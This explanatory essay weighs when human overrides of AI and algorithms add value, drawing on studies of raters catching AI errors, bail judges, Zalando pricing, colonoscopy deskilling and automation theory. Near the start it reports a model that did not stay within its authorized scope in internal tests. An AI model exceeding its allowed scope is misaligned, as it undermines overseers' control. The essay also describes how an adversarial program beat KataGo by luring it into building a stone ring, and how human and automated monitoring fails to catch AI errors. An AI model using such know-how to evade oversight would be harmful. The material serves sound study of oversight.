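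Stopping also reduced computing use less than one might expect. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, computing devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers' increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures measure only computing use, and the replacement work may have been less valuable.

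In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The company overrode a product launch rather than a single action. The decision is evidence of how one company weighed the risk, but it doesn't measure the value of the override. It does fit the distinction between ability and objective, since a chess player would have no comparable reason to put away a stronger engine.

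### Can people catch the errors?

This kind of override helps only if someone notices that the AI has gone wrong. Shi and colleagues (October 2026) tested how well people do that, using 3,957 questions from eight data sets. The questions covered whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive, and matters of fact, reasoning or fairness. The 416 raters came from an online pool of people who do AI-related tasks, and the researchers counted the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

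People answered some questions unaided and others with one of two kinds of help. One kind was up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, shown in random order. For the other, Gemini split the question into smaller parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The last two rows below are calculated from the percentages that Shi and colleagues report, with the human answer taken as final.

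| | Sonnet: people unaided | Sonnet: people shown possible answers | Gemini: people unaided | Gemini: people given smaller parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone correct | 65.3% | 65.3% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| People's answer correct | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| AI errors that people got right | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| People right, AI wrong ($p_c$) | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
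| People wrong, AI right ($p_s$) | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |

Unaided people were about as accurate as the models but made different mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have been right 78 percent of the time. A second model was less useful than a person because Sonnet and Gemini were more likely to fail on the same questions. Zöller and colleagues found the same in diagnosis.

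With help, people corrected far fewer of the models' errors, but they also spoiled fewer correct answers. With Gemini's help the second effect was larger, so people's accuracy rose to slightly above Gemini's own. Looking only at accuracy, one would see an improvement and miss the drop in corrected errors.

AI help may not be an improvement for someone whose job is to catch dangerous behaviour. By the figures in the table, unaided people did better overall than people with Gemini's help if letting an AI error through is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct answer. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, unaided people gave the wrong answer about 10 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for people with Sonnet's help and 15 percent for people with Gemini's.

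On a lie-detection test, people who picked from a list of answers chose the right one only 11 percent of the time when it was on the list but Sonnet had ranked a wrong answer first. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't simply have been deferring to it. Gemini often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, for example, it filled in 96 percent of the smaller parts itself.

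These comparisons are observational, as Shi and colleagues note, so they don't prove that the help caused the change. The models giving help couldn't search the web, while the models answering alone could on two of the data sets. On one of those, a test of factual accuracy, people did 26 points worse when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. Some of the missed corrections may therefore reflect bad advice rather than too much trust in good advice.

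The way the researchers chose the questions also partly explains the size of the opportunity. They kept only data sets on which their screening models scored below 70 percent. They required the answer keys to be at least 90 percent accurate, so some apparent corrections may be mistakes in the key. The 12.7 percent shows that people can catch errors the models make on hard questions. The figure would be much lower in everyday use, where the AI is usually right.

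Shi and colleagues also tried to get the benefit by having software, rather than a person, choose between the human and AI answers. They tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human–AI pair. Even with the best rule for each, the software did on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better alone. Like a human supervisor, it had difficulty recognising when the AI was wrong. One approach they recommend testing is to give people the evidence, such as search results, without the AI's verdict. In an earlier fact-checking study, people given help in this form were better at judging when to rely on the AI.

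## People as a reserve against rare failures

A person whose overrides lower an AI's average accuracy can still be worth keeping if she sometimes prevents a disaster. In an invented example, a program sets drug doses for 100,000 patients a year and gets 2 percent of them slightly wrong. A pharmacist reviews every dose and, like the reviewer discussed earlier, corrects 40 percent of the errors and spoils 3 percent of the correct doses. Over a year she corrects 800 doses and spoils 2,940, so patients get 2,140 more wrong doses than from the program alone.

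Now suppose that about once a year the program confuses micrograms with milligrams and sets a fatal dose, and that the hospital counts one such death as equal to 5,000 ordinary errors. Even if she has only a 50% chance of catching the fatal dose, the expected benefit outweighs her routine mistakes for the year by the equivalent of 360 ordinary errors, not counting her pay.

The hospital does much better if she reviews only the doses that an alarm flags. Suppose her habits stay the same and the alarm flags 1,000 doses a year, of which 200 are ordinary errors, along with four out of five fatal doses.

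| Per 100,000 patients | Reviews every dose | Reviews alarms only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary errors corrected | 800 | 80 |
| Correct doses spoiled | 2,940 | 24 |
| Expected gain from fatal doses stopped | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Net gain, in ordinary errors | +360 | +2,056 |

Restricting her to alarms also makes the result depend less on a guess about how often disasters happen. If the fatal dose comes once in ten years instead of every year, reviewing everything causes a net loss of 1,890 errors a year, while reviewing alarms still gains 256. This matters because a hospital that has never recorded such a dose can only put an upper limit on its frequency. The main weakness is that the alarm can miss fatal doses. With one fatal dose a year, reviewing everything becomes the better plan if the alarm catches fewer than about one in eight of them.

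### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. An equation puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 percent, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would now ignore the equation, because it doesn't take broken legs into account.

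In a 1989 review in *Science*, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported that clinicians who were free to overrule statistical predictions made too many exceptions. They changed more right conclusions into wrong ones than wrong ones into right ones, and would have done better to accept every prediction. The knee radiologists discussed earlier fit the same pattern. The three psychologists thought clinicians might gain something by overruling less often, but said that nobody had studied this adequately.

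A broken leg differs from most supposed exceptions because anyone can check it and it almost settles the outcome by itself. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has changed has neither property. A hospital could therefore require the pharmacist, before she overrides the program, to write down the fact she thinks it lacked. That would probably prevent more overrides that introduce errors than overrides that correct them, though this is a guess.

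A program that reads the doctor's notes may already have the information about the leg, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

### Why surprises keep coming

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, argues that such a list can never be complete. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) starts from the premises that resources are finite and conditions keep changing. Every system therefore works well only within some range of conditions. Woods explains in an Increment interview, *Dr. David D. Woods*, that the limits of that range also move, so a system can drift towards them without anyone altering it.

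Sooner or later, events push the system past its limits. A brittle system's performance then collapses, but in one with what Woods calls "graceful extensibility", people find new resources, change priorities and keep it working in a different way. Emergency department staff do this when a disaster brings in far more patients than they have beds for.

Woods regards these events as failures of people's model of their system, rather than as unlikely outcomes within that model. The hospital could estimate the value of catching a confusion of units because somebody had thought of that error, but it can't estimate the value of catching a failure nobody has imagined. Its dosing calculation therefore leaves out some of the failures the reserve is meant to catch.

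The argument is a convincing reason to keep some spare capacity, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether people should supply it. The evidence comes largely from case studies of organizations that adapted or failed to, which can't show how many organizations keep no reserve and never need one. People also misjudge their limits. In one of Woods's own examples, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, an organization under schedule pressure discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries.

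Woods calls a unit saturated when its current work uses up all its ability to respond. A pharmacist who reviews 100,000 doses a year gets through about 400 every working day, which leaves little time for unusual cases. A reserve needs slack, which looks like waste on an ordinary day. Woods warns that organizations under pressure to produce often cut this slack without realising what it was for.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

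The best-documented case of a rare failure in a very strong AI comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest Go program available to the public and far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but could not look inside the network. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, which did not learn from the games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

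The attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often did not detect that it was losing until one move before the capture.

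A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

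In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on positions from the attack. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though that network was searching very little. But the attacker started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks and two further defences. The table gives results from both projects.

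| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on examples of the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate version, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

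The attackers differ from row to row, so the rise from 47 to 65 percent doesn't mean KataGo got worse. The 72 percent comes from only 50 games, but it is still remarkable because searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The last row describes an experiment in which Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat nearly every attacker it had trained against. But a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 percent of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Training this attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the final KataGo. The attacker was less effective when KataGo searched more positions.

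For the other defence, the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, but the same type of attack beat it too. They now suspect that the weakness comes from the usual training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never learn to handle positions that don't come up in those games.

These defences made attacks harder and more resource-intensive, especially when KataGo searched deeply, but they did not remove the weakness. The newest official network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates they reported may not hold for later versions.

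KataGo's average strength did not reveal this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for about three years and, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited it. People could use the weakness only after a machine had found it. This counts against relying on people to notice hidden faults, and in favour of training other programs to look for them.

The case also supports a human reserve, because people easily learn to defend the positions that defeat KataGo. Someone supervising its play could have told it to save the ring of stones. But nobody tested such a supervisor, and she would have had to trust her own judgment over that of a program that was better than her at almost everything and put its chance of winning at 99 percent. An alarm triggered by low confidence would have gone off too late.

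Go also shows that a failure can be rare only because nobody is trying to cause it. The weakness almost never appeared in ordinary games, but the attacker exposed it nearly every time. Where an AI has opponents, as in fraud detection or computer security, its past failure rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail once one of them finds a weakness to exploit.

### What a reserve has to do

To stop a rare failure, a person has to meet several conditions at once:

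- She notices that something is wrong, or an alarm tells her.
- She has enough time to act before the harm is done.
- She understands the situation well enough to choose a better action.
- She still has the skill to carry it out.
- She doesn't make the same mistake as the AI.

She must meet all of these requirements to stop a failure. If she meets each one 87 percent of the time, given that she has met the others, she stops about half of all failures, as the dosing example assumed. At 70 percent, she stops only one in six, and having her review every dose would no longer be worthwhile.

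The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation undermines most of them. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate normal operation because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, including emergencies.

Noticing a failure is difficult because even highly motivated people can't watch a screen for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but KataGo's failure was not obvious. Parasuraman and Riley, in a later paper on how people use automation, also list failures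 of monitoring among the consequences of relying on it too much.

Understanding what a system is doing takes time. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has no such preparation, so if she must act at once, she has very little information to go on.

An operator's skill also fades when she has only watched the machine for years. She loses her timing and is slower to recall what she knows, yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

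Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in. The cost of keeping a person, $k$, can therefore rise as the AI improves.

This is the main drawback of restricting the pharmacist to alarms. She now sees about four doses a day instead of 400, which spares patients many of her mistakes but also takes away her practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that was impractical, train on a simulator. The pharmacist could set doses for past patients and compare them with the right answers without endangering anyone. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge thought training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses.

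Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, supported by scattered studies of plant operators, but it has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review based on case studies from three fields, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use software that marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

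In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to Sánchez, the detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

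If AI caused that fall, doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. But the examinations were not randomized, so the patients in the second period may have been different, or detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors' unaided performance declines after they have used AI.

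A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
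| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, so a large lasting loss of skill is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The results for the less experienced group are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning during the study, their mix of patients changed, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

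The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors did some examinations with AI and others without it during the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might disappear once the AI is gone. They cite a study in which people moved their eyes over a shorter distance when software marked the growths, which could plausibly become a habit.

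The Polish design is more useful for planning a reserve, because a person who has to take over from a failed AI was probably using it earlier that day, and an ability that returns weeks later won't help her. The Norwegian result is also less reassuring about experienced doctors than it looks. AI made no detectable difference to them even while it was switched on, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

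Other studies, unlike the Polish one, suggest that doctors don't lose skill by working with AI. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after AI arrived and found that detection without it held steady, though Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over so long a period anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at only six endoscopists and found that those trained with AI did better on quality measures later. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent, which seems fair.

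The doctors in these comparisons knew the AI was off, so the comparisons tested whether they could still find growths unaided, not whether they would notice if a working AI began to miss growths.

### Rules, second models and safe stops

The dosing example overstated the pharmacist's value by comparing her with no reserve at all. A line of code that rejects any dose above a fixed ceiling would stop nearly every case in which the program wrote milligrams for micrograms. It would cost almost nothing and would not be affected by fatigue. With that check installed, the pharmacist's review of alarms would still remove 56 ordinary errors each year, and she might also catch some unforeseen failures.

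A simple rule is the best reserve for a failure that people already understand. Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. That attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version, and KataGo lost little of its ordinary strength. But when they trained a new attacker against the protected version, it learned to use the ring of stones, which no rule covered.

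A second AI model can catch some errors that nobody has written a rule for. It can check every case in the time available, and its disagreement with the first model can be used to alert a person. This works only to the extent that the two models make different errors. The Go expert's method beat both KataGo and a separate program, Leela Zero, even when each searched 100,000 positions per move, so neither program could have been relied on to catch the other's mistakes.

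Without further training, the attacking program did much worse against new opponents, winning 6 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. That suggests some benefit from variety, although the attacker did worse partly because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. The studies of diagnosis and AI oversight discussed earlier also found that two language models shared more errors with each other than with people. A second model should therefore differ from the first in its training as well as its maker, and the hospital should check how often both are wrong together.

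Stopping is often better than either, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Bainbridge recommends automatic shut-down wherever it is simple and cheap. An AI agent running a research project overnight can usually wait until morning. A program that reads scans can leave an unusual image to a radiologist, but the hospital then needs one with enough time and practice to read it well. A safe stop only replaces people if the work can wait. Something also has to trigger the stop, and a system won't do that itself when it calculates a 99 percent chance that it is winning.

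The case for keeping a person in reserve is strongest when a system can't stop safely but the situation will hold for several minutes. An aircraft, for example, has to keep flying while someone deals with a fault. If there is time, the pilot can work out what is happening, ask a colleague, look out of the window or try something that no designer thought of.

If the failure takes only seconds, the operator can't do any of this. Bainbridge thought that such a system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the system if that response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If the failure is slightly slower, well-drilled manual responses may gain some time, but they require frequent practice on a realistic simulator and cover only the kinds of failure that someone has foreseen.

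## How to test whether override still adds value

To test whether its radiologists still improve on a program, a hospital needs three sets of answers for the same scans: the program's, those of radiologists working without it, and the final answers of radiologists who can see the program's answers and overrule them. The value of override, before costs and with all errors counted equally, is the accuracy of the final answers minus the accuracy of the program's. Comparing the final answers with the unaided ones shows whether the program is helping the radiologists or misleading them.

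### Running the comparison

The program's answers are easy to collect, because staff only have to store each one before a radiologist sees it. Establishing the correct answers takes much more work. They should come from a later test such as a biopsy or, failing that, from specialists who don't know which answer was the program's. The scans should be new to the program and match the hospital's usual mix of cases. A test set with extra AI errors, such as those planted in the Pakistan trial, gives people more to correct than they would normally have.

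Scoring everyone on the same scans also means the test needs far fewer scans. If a radiologist overrides 4 percent of the program's answers, the other 96 percent stay the same and can't affect the comparison. If the hospital instead used the program alone on one group of scans and added a radiologist for another, one group might contain harder scans. In the example in the next part, where the program errs 10 percent of the time, each group would also need about five times as many scans as a single shared set.

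People also change as they get used to a program. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this. A common design switches the advice on and off at random from case to case. If months of advice have made a doctor careless, her unaided answers get worse too, which can make the advice look better than it is.

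Wang and Baiocchi would give some people the program throughout, give it to others never, and start or stop it for the rest on staggered dates. On any given day, researchers can then make three comparisons:

- People who have just started, against people who have never had the program, for its immediate effect.
- Long-term users against people who have just started, for the effect of habit.
- People who have just lost the program, against people who have never had it, for its effect on unaided skill.

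A hospital that expects radiologists to take over when the program fails needs the comparison for unaided skill. The Polish colonoscopy study came close to measuring the effect on unaided skill, but it wasn't randomized. The staggered design gives less precise results than a simpler one with the same number of people, and it assumes that nobody updates the program during the trial. The design's inventors have so far tested it only in simulations.

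### An override ledger

A hospital can also record every override and its outcome. In a hypothetical example, a program reads 10,000 scans, and a radiologist reviews them all and overrides the program 400 times. A neutral override replaces one wrong answer with another.

| | Scans | Overrides | Correcting | Spoiling | Neutral | Net correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with metal implants | 2,000 | 100 | 70 | 25 | 5 | +45 |
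| All other patients | 8,000 | 300 | 50 | 235 | 15 | −185 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 120 | 260 | 20 | −140 |

With her overrides, the hospital got 140 fewer correct answers, or 1.4 per hundred scans. The 95 percent confidence interval for that loss is roughly 102 to 178, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. To measure the loss, the hospital only has to find out the right answer for the 400 scans she changed, because her answer and the program's are the same on the other 9,600.

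The result reverses if the errors she removes are on average more than 2.17 times as harmful as those she adds (260 divided by 120). Suppose the errors she removes are mostly missed tumours, the errors she adds are mostly false alarms, and the hospital counts a missed tumour as equal to three false alarms. She then prevents the equivalent of 360 false alarms and causes 260, a net gain of 100 over 10,000 reviews. If a false alarm costs \$500 in further tests, the gain is worth \$5 per scan, so her review has to cost less than that.

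The hospital should agree on these weights before anyone sees the ledger. Someone who chooses them afterwards can usually find a ratio that gives the answer they want.

The ledger also shows how much the hospital could gain by training her to choose better between her own answer and the program's. Shi and colleagues show that perfect choices would beat the better of the two sources by the correcting share or the spoiling share, whichever is smaller, which here is 1.2 points. If reviewing a hundred scans costs more than 1.2 extra correct answers are worth, better choices alone can't justify the cost, and she would have to start finding errors she now misses.

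### Blocking some overrides at random

A ledger of overrides works only if you can find out the right answer whichever decision took effect. A shop that cuts the price of its coats, for example, never learns how many it would have sold at the old price.

An override trial gets around this by not carrying out a random share of the overrides people attempt. The person enters her change as usual, the system records it, and a random draw determines whether it takes effect. The value of override is then

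$$V = a\,(\bar{Y}_{\text{carried out}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{blocked}}) - k$$

where $a$ is the share of cases in which she attempts an override, $\bar{Y}$ is the average result, and $k$ is the cost of keeping her. If the hospital in the example blocked half of the 400 overrides, it would expect about 30 percent of the final answers to be right where the override took effect (120 of 400) and 65 percent where the program's answer stood (260 of 400). A loss of 35 points on 4 percent of scans is again 1.4 points. She shouldn't know which overrides the system blocks, because she might then stop trying or start overriding more freely.

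*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials of this kind at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets the discounts on most products, and managers can override it with a lower price. In the first trial, Zalando used its own profit-margin forecasts to select the half of these overrides it expected to do worst, then blocked a random share of them for 15 days. The managers did not know about the trial. Blocking the overrides raised profit on the affected products by 237 percent. The increase was so large partly because some of those products would otherwise have lost money.

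The second trial covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of their expected quality. On products that managers had tried to reprice, blocking cut revenue by 38 percent and had no significant effect on profit overall. But blocking the half of overrides forecast to perform better reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to raise it, though not significantly. Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, conclude that the company should use the forecast to decide which overrides to allow.

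Because the forecast comes from the company's own pricing tools, that policy may wrongly reject an override based on information the tools lack, such as a sudden change in fashion. The company could guard against this by still carrying out a few randomly chosen overrides that it expects to fail.

A different problem arises when cases affect one another. Roemheld and Rao (2024), in *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*, warn against assigning products to a trial one by one, because a shopper may buy the coat with the lower price instead of a similar one. Zalando therefore assigned whole groups of similar products. The same problem can occur in a hospital, where a patient marked as urgent by a radiologist may take someone else's appointment.

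### When nobody may block an override

Researchers shouldn't block overrides where the harm could be serious and permanent, where the law assigns the decision to a person, or where the people affected have a right to refuse and haven't agreed. A bad discount costs a shop some money, but blocking a pharmacist who thinks a dose is fatal could kill the patient, and blocking a judge's order would take away a decision the law gives to her. For less serious decisions, an ethics committee might allow blocking if the person overriding the AI can insist on her change. Researchers would then compare cases by their original random assignment, including those where she insisted.

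Leaving overrides untested can also do harm. If a hospital's radiologist performs like the one in the ledger, its patients get 140 extra wrong answers for every 10,000 scans.

If a hospital can't block overrides, it can carry out all of them and ask a panel to judge the disputed scans without knowing which answer came from the AI. It can also run the test on old scans with known outcomes, although radiologists may behave differently when no patient is waiting.

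Researchers can also randomize the advice and leave the decision to the person. Wang and Baiocchi describe a trial in which a judge received an algorithm's assessment in randomly chosen cases and made every decision herself. Other researchers later used the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm and the algorithm alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) sets out the assumptions needed to learn from randomized recommendations. Researchers can learn most from this method about people whose decisions change with the advice, and little about an override that someone would make whatever the program recommended.

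### Bail judges and missing outcomes

Sometimes a person's decision to override makes it impossible to observe whether the override was right. When a bail judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates what would have happened, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020.

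The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again), so everyone had the same measurable aim.

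Some judges were more lenient than others, which is a difference in policy rather than skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_A(R_j)$$

$R_j$ is the share of defendants judge $j$ released, and $M_j$ is the share of those released who later committed misconduct. $M_A(R_j)$ is what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

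Court records give $R_j$ and $M_j$ directly. The difficulty is $M_A$, because judges had detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimated it in four steps:

1. Judges worked in rotation, so those on comparable shifts saw similar defendants.
2. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released.
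3. Some judges had released nearly everyone in the group, so their results were close to what would have happened if the court had released them all. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent.
4. They repeated this for other risk scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better, while 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 points for the 69 percent figure and 6 points for the 90 percent figure, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or above 20 percent.

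Angelova and colleagues also note that releasing everybody would have given a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, below the 15.9 percent among the people the judges released. Total misconduct would still have been higher, because the judges released 83 percent of defendants. About 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct under the judges' decisions, compared with nearly 15 if the court had released everyone.

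Better judges seemed to differ from the others mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm about as often and made similar use of the facts it already had. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted much misconduct. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while better judges showed no detectable change. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and money problems. Experience, political party and legal training did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

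These comparisons are less clear-cut than the main result. Individual scores were too noisy to identify the best 10 percent, so the researchers counted a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90 percent probability that she did worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who didn't beat the algorithm. Still, skill seemed to last, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

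The method also assumes that everyone has the same aim. A judge who released a mother to look after her children would count as mistaken if the mother then missed her court date. Angelova and colleagues tried several definitions of misconduct and several groups of defendants, and most judges still did worse than the algorithm. They suggest using the method in hiring, lending and medical testing. A hospital that assigned scans by rota could use it to study biopsy decisions, since the hospital learns for certain whether a patient had cancer only if it does a biopsy.

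### How many games a chess test needs

Detecting a small advantage takes many games. Suppose a person adds 10 Elo points to an engine, and the pair plays the same engine running alone on the same hardware. The Elo formula gives the pair an expected score of 0.5144 per game, compared with 0.5 for evenly matched players.

Suppose too that 77 percent of games are draws, the rate Krakowski and colleagues found in engine tournaments. A draw scores half a point and so adds almost nothing to the variance. A win or loss differs from that by half a point, which is 0.25 when squared. With 23 percent of games decisive, the variance per game is 0.23 × 0.25, or 0.0575.

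Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, which is the significance level, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which is the power. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number of games is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.0575}{0.0144^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

| Elo points the person adds | Expected score | Games needed |
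| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.571 | 90 |
| 35 | 0.550 | 180 |
| 20 | 0.529 | 550 |
| 10 | 0.514 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.507 | 8,700 |

Nobody has run a tournament of that size for centaurs. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, only 61 percent of the 96 games between centaurs and engines were draws. Fewer draws mean more variance, so those games could reliably detect only an advantage of about 60 points or more. The 2017 Ultimate Challenge had 781 games, 77 percent of them drawn. Even if every game had matched a centaur against an equal engine, they could reliably have detected only an advantage of about 17 points or more. The results are therefore consistent with both Schoupal's belief that people had nothing left to add and Molina's belief that they added too little to matter.

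A hospital faces the same problem when a trial finds no significant benefit from its radiologists. That result alone doesn't justify removing them, because the trial may have been too small. The hospital should first decide on the smallest benefit it would pay for, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it.

Chess players could get an answer with fewer tournaments by testing only the overrides. For each position in which a person overrode the engine, they could have the engine play the game out many times from the person's move and many times from the engine's. ZackS's queen move in 2005 would be a good candidate. Because an engine would play the rest of the game, a move that fits the person's plan might do worse in this test than it would if she kept playing.

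### Saves that almost never happen

If the person is there to prevent rare disasters, even a long record without one proves little. Let $p$ be the chance per case that she makes a useful override. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

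After 3,000 cases without a useful override, the true rate could therefore still be almost 1 in 1,000. Whether that is low enough to stop reviewing depends on the stakes. If a review costs \$50 and a useful override is worth \$1,000,000, review breaks even at one useful override in 20,000 cases. At that rate, the hospital would have an 86 percent chance of seeing none in 3,000 cases, so it should expect none even when review is worth its cost. To rule out the break-even rate, it needs about 60,000 cases without a useful override.

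Those 60,000 reviews cost \$3 million, the value of three saves. With other figures, the cost would still equal the value of three saves, because the hospital always needs three times as many cases as it takes to produce one save at the break-even rate. If one save happens during the test, the hospital needs about 95,000 cases in total.

The cases also have to be independent, and they rarely are. A faulty scanner might produce hundreds of misleading images in a week and none for the next five years. In that case, 60,000 scans from one hospital with one scanner contain much less information than 60,000 independent scans would. Earlier results also become less informative when the program is updated, because the new version may fail in different ways.

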